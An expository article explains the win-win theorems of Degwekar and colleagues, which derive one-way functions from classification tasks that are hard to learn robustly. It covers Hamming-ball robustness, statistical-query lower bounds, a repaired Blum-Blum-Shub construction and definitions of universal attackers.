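# Win-win theorems linking hard robust classification to cryptography

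## Robust classification and the cryptographic terms needed

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. Researchers first saw such attacks in spam filtering and malware detection, and later in image and voice recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can change a neural network's output. A robust classifier withstands these changes, meaning that for most inputs it gives the correct label to every point within a fixed distance of the input.

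Robust classifiers have been hard to build. For some tasks none may exist, and for others one may exist that no learning algorithm can find in a reasonable time. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) studied the second kind of task in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* and found that the difficulty of learning, suitably defined, can be used to build cryptography. The result is called "win-win" because either a learner can find the robust classifier or cryptographers gain a new source of hard problems. Stating it precisely requires terms from both learning theory and cryptography.

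### Two distributions and two kinds of error

A classification task consists of two probability distributions, D0 and D1, on strings of n bits. Someone picks a label b, which is 0 or 1, draws a string x from D_b and gives x to the classifier, which has to output b. For example, D0 might produce pictures of cats and D1 pictures of dogs, each encoded as bits.

The learner gets labelled samples but no description of D0 or D1. If the task were fixed, a programmer could build the right classifier into the learner beforehand, so the theory uses a task family, which is a probability distribution over tasks. One task is drawn at random, and the learner gets information about it only through the samples. Most of the theorems require D0 and D1 to be samplable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can generate strings from each distribution using random bits.

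Write f for the true labelling, h for the learned classifier and D for the distribution of inputs. The ordinary error of h is the chance of a wrong label on a fresh input:

Pr over X from D of [ h(X) ≠ f(X) ]

The same formula is central to the standard mathematical model of learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that the model treats the number of labelled examples a learner uses separately from its running time. An efficient learner also must not output a classifier that is itself very slow to run. All three measures matter below, because robust learning can fail on any one of them.

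Robust error needs a measure of how far an attacker may move an input. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2. The ball B(x, ε) is the set of all strings within distance ε of x. With n = 100, a ball of radius 1 holds 101 strings and a ball of radius 10 holds about 19 trillion. The robust error of h is the chance that the ball around a fresh input contains at least one mistake:

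Pr over X from D of [ some Y in B(X, ε) has h(Y) ≠ f(Y) ]

Since X lies in its own ball, robust error is never smaller than ordinary error.

There is a wrinkle in this formula. An altered string may be one that neither D0 nor D1 ever produces, and then it has no true label f(Y) to compare with. In their formal definition Degwekar and colleagues go by the label of the original string instead. A classifier R is ε-robust if, for b = 0 and for b = 1,

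Pr over x from D_b of [ R(x′) = b for every x′ in B(x, ε) ] ≥ 0.99

A classifier can meet this condition only if the two distributions are well separated. If the ball around a string from D0 shares a point with the ball around a string from D1, R must misclassify that point for one of the two strings.

A classifier with no ordinary error can still have a robust error of 100 per cent. Suppose every string has 100 bits. Strings from D0 start with a 0, and each of the other 99 bits is 1 with probability 0.1. Strings from D1 start with a 1, and each of the other 99 bits is 1 with probability 0.9. A classifier that outputs the first bit has ordinary error 0, but its robust error at ε = 1 is 100 per cent, because flipping the first bit changes the answer on every input. A classifier that outputs the majority of all 100 bits is much more robust. A typical string from D0 has about ten 1s, so an attacker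 who may flip 20 bits can raise the count only to about 30, well short of half. The majority rule has robust error below one in a million even at ε = 20, although its ordinary error is very slightly higher than that of the first-bit rule.

The robust rule is easy to find here. Two of the constructions in the paper by Degwekar and colleagues keep the giveaway first bit but use cryptographic tools to replace the other 99 with a signal that can be read only with a secret key or an infeasible computation.

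### The cryptographic vocabulary

An algorithm is "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that for some constant c, it takes at most nᶜ steps on every input of length n once n is large. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers is efficient because it takes about n² steps, while trying every n-bit password is not, because it takes 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100, that is ten thousand steps against roughly 10³⁰. The definition is crude, since it counts an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps as efficient, and Degwekar and colleagues warn that they use it only as a proxy for what is feasible.

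A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it drops below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. The chance of guessing an n-bit key in one try, 1/2ⁿ, is negligible, but a chance of 1/n³ is not. Cryptographers chose this threshold because an attacker who makes polynomially many attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has a negligible chance overall.

Two distributions X and Y can be close in two different senses. The first is that their statistical distance is small. This distance is the largest value of |Pr[X is in S] − Pr[Y is in S]| over all sets S of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For example, a fair coin is at distance 0.1 from a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each set S amounts to a test ("is the outcome in S?"), and the definition puts no limit on how long the test takes.

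Two distributions X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time test T, the gap |Pr[T(X) = 1] − Pr[T(Y) = 1]| is negligible. Some theorems use a weaker version, in which the gap only has to stay below a stated constant such as 0.1.

Two distributions can be statistically far apart even though no efficient test can distinguish them, as a pseudorandom generator shows. It is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed, say of n bits, into a longer string, say of 2n bits, that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Stream ciphers use this idea to expand a short key into a long mask for a message. The outputs are statistically very far from random because n-bit seeds can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings. A test that tried every seed would accept all the generator's outputs and at most one random string in 2ⁿ, but trying up to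 2ⁿ seeds is infeasible for large n. Two samplable distributions related in this way form a far-but-indistinguishable pair, and much of the proof of the win-win theorem consists of finding such a pair inside a hard classification task.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Formally, f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and if, for every polynomial-time algorithm A, the following probability is negligible:

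Pr over random x of [ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ]

A only has to find an input with the same output as x, which need not be x itself. The textbook candidate for a one-way function is multiplication of two large random primes, which is reversed by factoring. This example is now more doubtful. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that the weaknesses extend to anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, an encryption system that fails if factoring is easy. None of this amounts to a published fast method for factoring,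 and a one-way function can exist even if multiplication is not one.

Another candidate, more important for robust classification, comes from noisy codes. It takes a random binary matrix A, a secret bit string s and a string e with few 1s, and outputs A together with sA + e, with all arithmetic modulo 2. The output is easy to compute, but recovering s from it is believed to be hard. This belief is closely tied to the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, which states that no efficient test can distinguish sA + e from a random string.

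A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_k, one for each secret key k. An efficient algorithm cannot distinguish F_k from a function whose values were chosen at random, even if it queries F_k at as many inputs as it has time for. Engineers assume that AES, the block cipher that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, behaves roughly this way. A learner that has seen many pairs (x, F_k(x)) cannot predict the value at a new x noticeably better than chance, because doing so would distinguish F_k from a random function.

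In all the systems so far, the sender and receiver must share a key. Public-key encryption removes that need. The receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps secret a second key that is needed to decrypt efficiently. RSA is the classic example, and a current one is ML-KEM, a standard that the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers at Anthropic recently found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, but CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, judges that the attack would need vastly more computation against the present standards than the best earlier attacks.

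The last tool, an error-correcting code, requires no secrets or unproved assumptions. It is a pair of algorithms, Encode and Decode. Encode adds redundancy to a message, and Decode recovers the message even after someone has changed a limited number of symbols. The simplest code repeats each bit three times and decodes by majority vote, so 101 becomes 111000111 and can be recovered after any single flip. This code is weak against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip, because two flips in the same block corrupt a message bit however long the message is. Better codes spread every message bit over the whole codeword. Degwekar and colleagues use codes that decode efficiently after an attacker has flipped any set of positions up to a constant fraction of the total, which can be close to one quarter. Encoding a hidden signal with such a code protects it from small perturbations, so anyone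 who can read the signal can classify robustly.

### What cryptography rests on

One-way functions are the minimum that most cryptography needs. The exceptions are systems like the one-time pad, in which the key is as long as everything it will ever encrypt. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom generators, pseudorandom functions and shared-key encryption from any one-way function, and each of these also yields a one-way function. Public-key encryption implies one-way functions too, but it is considered the stronger assumption because no one knows a general way to build it from them.

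Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle an open question by showing that P does not equal NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and NP is the class of those where a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which is slow to fill in and quick to check. If P equalled NP, anyone could reverse any efficient function f, so one-way functions could not exist. Given an output y, whether some input that begins with 0 produces y is an NP question, so a polynomial-time algorithm could answer it and fix the first bit. Repeating this for each remaining bit would give an n-bit input that produces y after n rounds.

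Whether P equals NP is still an open question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson is more hopeful. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the problem that researchers had long regarded as an easier first step. Two days later, according to Basu and Sabin, he wrote that a proof for P and NP now felt near.

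Even such a proof would not give us one-way functions. It would show that some NP problem has hard instances, but these might be rare and nobody might know how to produce them. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, and it also needs a way to generate hard instances together with their solutions. Degwekar and colleagues point out that a one-way function f provides this, since anyone who picks x and computes f(x) has both an instance and its solution.

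### Five cases for a task

Suppose ordinary classification is easy for some task and the attacker may move inputs by up to ε. Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn sorted the possibilities for robust classification into four cases, and a follow-up paper with Yin Tat Lee added another, which comes second below. Degwekar and colleagues call the cases worlds and number them as follows.

1. No robust classifier exists, whatever the computing power or the amount of data. Mathematicians have constructed tasks of this kind. For natural tasks such as recognising animals it looks less likely, since people seem to be fairly robust classifiers themselves.
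2. A robust classifier exists, but every one is too slow to run. Degwekar and colleagues gave examples, using functions that efficient algorithms cannot compute better than by guessing.
3. A fast robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much data. In one known task, telling apart two bell-shaped distributions in many dimensions, robust learning needs polynomially more samples than ordinary learning. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn showed that the extra factor is never more than proportional to the dimension, which limits how much this case can explain.
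4. A fast robust classifier exists and a moderate number of samples determines one, but no efficient algorithm can find it from them.
5. Everything is feasible: a fast robust classifier exists, and an efficient learner finds it from a moderate number of samples. A task may belong here without anyone having discovered the right algorithm.

The boundaries between the cases are only as precise as the definition of polynomial time, and they depend on the perturbation size ε. The same task can fall under case 5 when ε is small and case 1 when it is large.

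Cases 4 and 5 can look alike from the outside, because in both a good classifier exists and the known training methods may all fail to find it. Learning theorists have long used cryptography to construct unlearnable tasks. The strongest hardness results in Servedio's survey, which hold whatever form the learner's output takes, rest on average-case assumptions like those used in cryptography. The win-win theorem instead derives cryptography from unlearnable tasks. Informally, if a samplable task has an efficient robust classifier but is hard to learn robustly, then one-way functions exist. This applies to case 4 under a demanding definition of "hard to learn", which requires one efficient perturbation attacker to defeat every efficiently learned classifier without looking at it.

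## The first tasks where data suffice but computation does not

Early explanations of why small perturbations fool classifiers did not involve computing time. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proposed that the obstacle to learning a robust classifier could be computation. They proved that lack of data is unlikely to be the obstacle for a broad set of tasks, then constructed a task on which a large class of learning algorithms fails even though a modest number of samples is enough to determine a robust classifier.

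### Counting the candidate classifiers

The theorem about data applies to a family of tasks in which every task has a classifier with robust error at most δ. Choose one such classifier for each task and call the collection F. Given enough time, a learner can then find a classifier with robust error at most δ + δ′, with probability at least 2/3, from a number of samples proportional to

(δ + δ′) / δ′² × log |F|

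The learner tries every classifier in F, measures its robust error on the samples and keeps the best. This works unless a bad candidate happens to do well on the samples. Suppose that the right classifier makes no robust errors, and call a candidate bad if its robust error is at least 10 per cent on one of the two classes. A bad candidate makes no robust errors on s samples from that class with probability at most 0.9ˢ, so the probability that any bad candidate does so is at most |F| × 0.9ˢ. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, about 6,600 samples from each class bring this bound below one third. Doubling the number of candidates requires only about seven more samples from each class.

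The learner takes too long to run, though, because it has to go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates (roughly 10³⁰¹), and measuring the robust error of even one means checking every point in the ball around each sample.

If a family contains at most about 2ᵈ tasks, where d is the number of coordinates in an input, about d samples are enough for robust learning. This covers the known task with two bell-shaped distributions, where ordinary learning needs one sample and robust learning needs at least about √d. Bubeck and colleagues handle an infinite family by replacing it with a finite set of tasks that includes a close approximation to each of its members. For example, if a neural network with w weights and ℓ layers can generate a close approximation of the inputs in each class, the number of samples needed is at most about w × ℓ, times a logarithmic factor. This bound is modest by the standards of the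 theory, but it exceeds a billion samples for a generator with a billion weights.

### A task that defeats methods based on averages

An unconditional proof that no efficient algorithm can learn a task of this kind would also prove that P differs from NP. Bubeck and colleagues therefore proved hardness only for statistical-query algorithms, a restricted type that Michael Kearns defined in the 1990s. Such an algorithm submits a function h with values between 0 and 1 and receives the averages of h over D0 and D1, each with an error of at most τ. It never receives individual samples. For example, it can query the fraction of each class whose first coordinate is above 2. An algorithm with real data can estimate such an average from about 1/τ² samples. Many standard training methods fit this description because they adjust a classifier using averages over the data.

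The hard task starts from two distributions on the number line that agree on many moments (averages of powers). For example, let distribution A take the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and let distribution B take the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, and so does the standard bell curve. These three quantities therefore cannot distinguish A, B and the bell curve, even though the closest values of A and B are 0.73 apart. The average fourth power does separate A from B, since it is 1 for A and 3 for B. The general construction places the values at the roots of two neighbouring Hermite polynomials and matches the first m moments of the bell curve, for any m. As m grows, the gap between A and B shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Adding a little random noise to each value then makes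 both distributions smooth.

The next step hides this pattern in d-dimensional space by choosing k perpendicular directions at random. Along each of them, inputs from class 0 follow A and inputs from class 1 follow B, while in all other directions both classes follow the bell curve. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can measure an input along them and determine its class. This method is also robust, because an attacker has to shift many of the k measurements at once, which requires moving the input by about √(k/m) in total.

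An algorithm that does not know the hidden directions learns almost nothing from its queries. There are exponentially many possible sets of nearly perpendicular directions, and each query gives a noticeable signal for only a tiny fraction of them. For the rest, the oracle can answer as though both classes were pure Gaussian noise. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries, even if each answer is far more precise than an estimate from polynomially many samples could be. About d samples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time.

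The tolerated perturbation is small, though. It grows slightly more slowly than the square root of log d, while the inputs have length about √d. With a million coordinates, and ignoring constants, the perturbation is less than 4 and the inputs have length about 1,000.

So far the task is hard even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that reveals the label: it is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. A simple linear classifier can learn the task from this coordinate, but an attacker who may move inputs by more than ρ can always set it to 0, which leaves the learner with the original problem. Degwekar and colleagues call this the "BPR trick", after the three authors' initials. It turns any task that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense into one that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. The trick does separate ordinary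 from robust learning, but the hardness comes from the original task, and the attacker only removes the coordinate that made it easy.

### What the restricted model leaves out

The statistical-query result needs no unproved assumption, but it does not rule out algorithms that work with individual samples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by finding the most similar training example. Bubeck and colleagues believed that such methods fail on their task but could not prove it. They believed this partly because the only problems then known to be exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms involved linear equations over finite fields, which Gaussian elimination solves.

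Another kind of exception arises in a close relative of their task, finding a hidden direction when the values along it are exact or almost exact. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) gave an efficient algorithm for this in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*. In the simplest case, the values are whole numbers. Any d + 1 samples in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and their values along the hidden direction satisfy the same relation. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, recovers these whole numbers, and linear algebra then gives the direction. Restricted models of computation do not capture this method.

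It does not solve the task of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, however, because it tolerates only an exponentially small amount of noise, and their task has much more. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) solves a noiseless version from d + 1 samples, but it also does not invalidate the known statistical-query bounds.

Which training methods the statistical-query model covers is also in some doubt. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn counted stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, among statistical-query methods. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), this holds only if each step averages over a batch that is large relative to the numerical precision. With fine enough precision, gradient descent on small batches can imitate any learner that works from samples. We can infer little from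 this about how networks behave in ordinary training, but a statistical-query bound cannot by itself show that gradient descent will fail.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues gave better evidence that the task is hard for every efficient algorithm in *Continuous LWE* (2020). They studied a close variant in which the values along the hidden direction are evenly spaced, so the data form thin parallel layers. An efficient algorithm for telling these layers from pure noise would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximately solving the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. The result extends to several hidden directions, which robust classification needs to keep the classes far enough apart. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later showed that telling the layers from noise is at least as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations. Much of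 lattice cryptography relies on the hardness of LWE.

### A task built from repeated squaring

By then, another task was already known to be hard for all efficient algorithms, not just those restricted to statistical queries, under a cryptographic assumption. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) starts with an ordinary pseudorandom generator that stretches n/2 random bits into n. One class consists of the generator's outputs and the other of truly random strings. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guessing.

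A slow classifier can still be very robust. The generator has at most 2ⁿᐟ² outputs, and fewer than 2^(0.47n) strings lie within n/10 flips of each one, so fewer than 2^(0.97n) of the 2ⁿ strings are that close to any output. For n = 1,000, the probability that a random string is that close is below one in a billion. A classifier that searches for the nearest output and checks whether it is within n/20 flips therefore withstands an attacker who can flip up to n/20 bits.

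This robust classifier is too slow to run. For a task with a fast one, Bubeck and colleagues needed a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. They chose the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which uses a number N = pq, where p and q are large secret primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. In the form that Degwekar and colleagues give, it starts from a random x₀ and squares repeatedly:

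xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁² mod N

At each step before the last, it outputs one bit, for instance whether xᵢ is odd. At the last step, it outputs x_m in full. If p = 7 and q = 11, then N = 77, and repeatedly squaring 4 modulo 77 gives 16, then 25 (256 mod 77), then 9 (625 mod 77). With m = 3, the output is 0 because 16 is even, 1 because 25 is odd, and then the number 9.

Someone who knows p and q can run this backwards. The number 9 has four square roots modulo 77 (3, 25, 52 and 74), but only 25 is a square modulo 77, so 25 must have come before 9. In the same way, 16 came before 25. Since 16 is even and 25 is odd, they match the output bits 0 and 1. A random string would pass this test with probability about 1/2^(m+1), because its last number must be a square and all m − 1 bits must match.

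If the quadratic residuosity assumption is true, no efficient algorithm that lacks p and q can distinguish the outputs from random strings. The assumption is that squares modulo N are hard to distinguish from non-squares that pass the known quick tests. It is false if factoring is easy, so the current doubts about RSA apply to it too.

A string from class 0 is a 0 followed by an output of the generator, and a string from class 1 is a 1 followed by random bits. (The original paper has the two classes the other way round.) The first bit serves as the extra coordinate did in the earlier task. Reading it is enough for ordinary classification, but the attacker overwrites it with a 0. The learner then has to distinguish generator outputs from random bits, and under the assumption no efficient learner beats guessing by a useful margin. The attacker changes at most one bit and does not need to look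 at the classifier.

The number of possible tasks is at most exponential in the length of N, so by the counting theorem a number of samples proportional to that length is enough. The assumption even allows the learner to know N. Since N determines p and q, such a learner has all the information it needs for the trapdoor test and lacks only the time to factor N.

### The trapdoor's weakness and its repair

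Bubeck and colleagues concluded that the trapdoor gives an efficient classifier as robust as the slow one. Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in this step. The test recognises an intact output, but an attacker can also damage the last number, where the backward calculation starts. In the example, flipping the final bit of 9 turns it into 8, which is not a square modulo 77, so the test rejects the string. Damage to the other bits matters less, since the classifier could accept strings in which most of them match.

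A classifier with the trapdoor can still undo a few flips by brute force. To withstand c flips in a string of n bits, it runs the test on every string within distance c, of which there are about nᶜ. This takes polynomial time if c is fixed, but not if c grows with n. For a string of 10,000 bits, one flip means about 10,000 tests and two flips about 50 million, but ten flips mean more than 10³³. Nobody knew a better method, and Degwekar and colleagues note that recognising the outputs with the last number deleted, even given p and q, is a long-standing open question in computational number theory.

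An error-correcting code solves this problem. Each example in class 0 becomes a 0 followed by Encode(generator output), and each example in class 1 becomes a 1 followed by Encode(random bits). The robust classifier ignores the first bit, decodes the rest and applies the trapdoor test to the result. If the attacker flips no more bits than the code can correct, which can be a constant fraction of the string, the test runs on exactly the original bits.

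The code does not make learning easier, because Encode is public. If an efficient learner could classify the encoded strings, anyone could encode a string and use the learned classifier to distinguish generator outputs from random bits. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues acknowledge the gap and point to this repair in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019), which merges the two earlier papers. The repaired task still depends on the secrecy of two prime factors. This assumption is stronger than necessary, since Degwekar and colleagues obtained the same kind of task from pseudorandom functions and therefore from any one-way function.

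## What counts as a task that is hard to classify robustly

In the repaired Blum-Blum-Shub task, one simple attack defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Degwekar and colleagues use this property as their general definition of hardness (Definition 4.5).

### The definition clause by clause

The definition describes an experiment with five steps:

1. A sampling algorithm draws a task (D0, D1) from the task family.
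2. A polynomial-time learner draws as many samples from D0 and D1 as it has time for and outputs a classifier R of polynomial size.
3. A fair coin picks a label b, and a fresh input x comes from D_b.
4. A perturbation attacker P of polynomial size receives x, may draw samples of its own, and outputs a string x′ within distance ε of x.
5. R labels x′.

The family is hard to learn robustly if there is a single attacker P for which every polynomial-time learner gets

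Pr [ R(x′) = b ] ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount

In the repaired task, step 1 chooses the secret primes p and q, and P overwrites the first bit. The probability covers every random choice in the experiment, including the choice of the task. A learner that happens to guess p does well on that one task, but this is too rare to matter.

A classifier that always outputs 0 is right half the time whatever the attacker does, so no definition of "hard" can require every learner's success rate to fall below 1/2. "Hard" is a much stronger condition than "not robustly learnable". If the best learned classifier labels 80 per cent of the attacked inputs correctly, it is far from robust, but the task is not hard in this sense.

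The definition also fixes P before the learner is chosen, so P must defeat even learners designed with P in mind, such as one that runs P on its own samples and trains on the results.

### Unlearnable or non-existent

Definition 4.5 has a second version, for tasks where no efficient robust classifier exists. It drops the learner and requires that every classifier R of polynomial size do no better than chance on x′. R must be allowed to depend on the task, because a classifier fixed in advance and given only samples would be a learner. In a proof about noisy codewords, Degwekar and colleagues let an algorithm with unlimited time study the code and pick the best efficient classifier for it. They show that even this classifier does no better than chance if a strengthened form of the LPN assumption holds.

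The learning version does not itself guarantee that a robust classifier exists, so Degwekar and colleagues separately prove that one exists for each task they construct. An efficient robust classifier has a description of polynomial length. If every task in the family has such a classifier, then by the counting theorem of Bubeck and colleagues a learner with unlimited time needs only polynomially many samples, so the difficulty is computational rather than a shortage of data.

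### Why a single task cannot be hard to learn

Suppose the repaired task always used the same primes p and q. Some learner has p and q written into its code, so it can ignore its samples, output the trapdoor classifier and succeed. The definition covers every polynomial-time learner, so this one counts even if nobody could write it down because the factors of this particular N are unknown.

The same argument works for any fixed task with an efficient robust classifier. A fixed task is a sequence with one task for each input length, so the learner needs either one program that covers all lengths or a different built-in classifier for each. The argument is consistent with the counting theorem, which requires no samples when there is only one candidate.

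If a family contains only n² tasks, a learner can store a robust classifier for each of them, run P on its samples and keep the classifier that labels the results best. The right classifier labels about 99 per cent of the results correctly, so P fails. A hard family therefore needs more than polynomially many tasks, and the repaired task has exponentially many.

Bubeck and colleagues also define a classification task as a family of pairs of distributions, but they assign the pairs no probabilities, and a learner has to succeed on every pair. A family can therefore be hard because each learner fails on some rare pair, which may differ between learners. Degwekar and colleagues instead require that learners fail on a randomly drawn task, which is the average-case hardness that cryptography needs.

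A single task can be hard in the sense that no efficient robust classifier for it exists. Whether a task is hard to learn is a meaningful question only for a family of tasks. For example, if an efficient robust classifier exists for telling cats from dogs, a learner for that one task could simply have the classifier built in.

### Two strong demands and their weaker alternatives

Degwekar and colleagues call their attacker "constructive" and "universal". It is constructive because an efficient algorithm actually finds the bad inputs, and universal because the same algorithm works against every efficiently learned classifier. (Work on image recognition uses "universal perturbation" for something else, a single change that fools one model on most images.)

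Without the first demand, a bad input only has to exist somewhere in the ball. A learned classifier R would then count as defeated if

Pr over x from D_b [ some x′ in B(x, ε) has R(x′) ≠ b ] ≥ 0.5

This definition is close to the negation of robustness, and Bubeck and colleagues measure robust error in the same way. Degwekar and colleagues rejected it as a definition of hardness because it leaves open how difficult the bad inputs are to find. They argue that nobody has to worry about bad inputs that no efficient algorithm can find. This argument mostly covers accidents too, because adding random noise to an input is itself an efficient attack, so bad inputs that ordinary noise often hits are easy to find.

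Without the second demand, the attacker may query R before choosing x′. Many more tasks might count as hard under this adaptive definition, and it is closer to an attack on a system already in use. Degwekar and colleagues could not use it because their proof builds two distributions from the attacker's outputs, and those distributions must not change with the classifier. They do not know whether the adaptive definition also yields cryptography.

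The strong demands make a constructed task a better example of hardness, because one simple attacker must defeat every learner. They also weaken the win-win theorem, because all known learners can fail on a task that has no universal attacker.

### Three test cases

A simple example shows why the existence of a robust classifier has to be a separate condition. Let D0 be uniform over the 100-bit strings with an even number of 1s and D1 uniform over those with an odd number, and let the attacker flip at most one bit. Counting the 1s classifies ordinary inputs perfectly, but no classifier is robust, because a single flip moves any string into the other class.

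An attacker that always flips the first bit defeats the counting rule, but a learner designed for this attack can reverse the rule's answers. A better attacker flips the first bit with probability 1/2. The result is a uniformly random string whichever class x came from, so every classifier is right exactly half the time, however long it runs. This one task satisfies the inequality in both versions of Definition 4.5, but it is useless for cryptography because the attacked inputs from the two classes have the same distribution, so there is no difference for a secret key to reveal.

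Other tasks without a robust classifier may not have a universal attacker. Bubeck and colleagues discuss a model by Fawzi and colleagues in which a smooth function turns a vector of d Gaussian random numbers into an image. The vector has length about √d, but for any classifier, a shift of constant length can turn a typical vector into one whose image is misclassified. This happens because, in high dimensions, any region with a sizeable share of the Gaussian distribution lies close to almost all of the rest. The argument shows that misclassified inputs are nearby, but it does not provide one algorithm that finds them for every classifier.

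Bad inputs can also exist but be infeasible to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) built an example from digital signatures in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. The holder of a secret key can sign messages, anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures, and no efficient algorithm can forge a signature on a new message. Each input in their task contains a message, a public key and n copies of a short string. The input is in class 1 if the string is a valid signature of the message, and in class 0 otherwise. An error-correcting code protects the message and the key, so only the copies are open to attack. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid.

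To change a 1 into a 0, an attacker must damage all n copies, which takes more flips than the rules allow. Changing a 0 into a 1 takes very few flips, but those flips must write a valid signature into one of the copies. An efficient attacker almost never manages this, even if it can query the classifier. An attacker with unlimited time can find a signature by brute force and fool the classifier on all of class 0, which is half of all inputs. The classifier therefore fails the existence-only standard but meets the constructive one.

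However, this weakness is specific to that classifier. A classifier for the same task that outputs 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid also withstands unlimited attackers, because fewer than n/4 flips are allowed, which is too few to affect half of the copies.

A second construction by Garg and colleagues makes the task itself vulnerable. It starts from a task that is hard to learn robustly, such as the repaired one, and attaches a short signature and an encoded public key to each input. The classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise reads the label from the first bit. An attacker with unlimited time can overwrite that bit and forge a new signature, which defeats every efficiently learned classifier. An efficient attacker cannot forge the signature, so the classifier either rejects its altered inputs or labels them correctly.

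This works only if a rejection counts as a success for the classifier. Definition 4.5 does not allow rejection, since R must output 0 or 1. An efficient attacker can then overwrite the first bit and scramble the signature, which leaves the classifier with the original hard problem. The task is therefore hard to classify robustly unless the classifier may reject inputs.

This gap between efficient and unlimited attackers cannot arise for every input distribution. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that, when an input's coordinates are independent, an efficient attacker can find bad inputs by changing a vanishing fraction of the coordinates. Garg and colleagues also prove that, for samplable inputs, a noticeable gap implies that some NP problems are hard on average.

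The remaining case is a task that only adaptive attackers can defeat. For a toy version, let each input contain three copies of its label, let the attacker flip one copy, and suppose that every available classifier can read only one. An adaptive attacker finds out which copy the classifier reads and flips it, so the classifier is always wrong. An attacker that cannot look has to choose blindly, and whatever it does, at least one of the three classifiers is right at least two times in three. No classifier here is robust, but the task is not hard under Definition 4.5. (The limit on reading is artificial, of course, since a majority vote over the copies would be robust.)

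*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task with this property under strong cryptographic assumptions. In its somewhat different setting, the attacker may submit any input that looks natural, the defender may flag suspicious inputs, and a question can have many correct answers. Every question has a level, and a correct answer to a question of level ℓ is itself a question at least √ℓ levels higher. Reaching higher levels takes step-by-step computation that no one can shorten by much.

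The attacker takes a published model and feeds the model's answers back to it. If training took a million steps, about two thousand rounds are enough to reach level one million, and around that level the model runs out of prepared answers and makes a mistake. The attacker uses encrypted questions to which it holds the key, so the question that causes the mistake looks like any other. The attacker has to query the model to find this question, because it depends on the model. A fixed attack would fail, because a defender could wait for the question and then answer it after roughly another thousand steps of computation, up to a polynomial factor.

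Gluch and colleagues proved that a task with only one correct label per input cannot behave like this if the stronger side has more than quadratically greater resources than its opponents. Every learnable classification task then has either one attack that defeats all the smaller defenders or one defence that withstands all the smaller attackers. The question is still open for smaller advantages.

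## How a hard task yields a one-way function

A universal attacker turns each class of a task into a fixed distribution of attacked inputs. In a hard task these two distributions are far apart, but no efficient learner can tell them apart well, and this is enough to build a one-way function. Degwekar and colleagues prove this as Theorem 9.1, which makes two assumptions about a task family:

- Each task has a classifier R that, for at least 90 per cent of inputs x from either class, gives the right label on the whole ball B(x, ε).
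- One efficient attacker P, which moves inputs by at most ε, holds every efficiently learned classifier to a success rate of at most 0.6.

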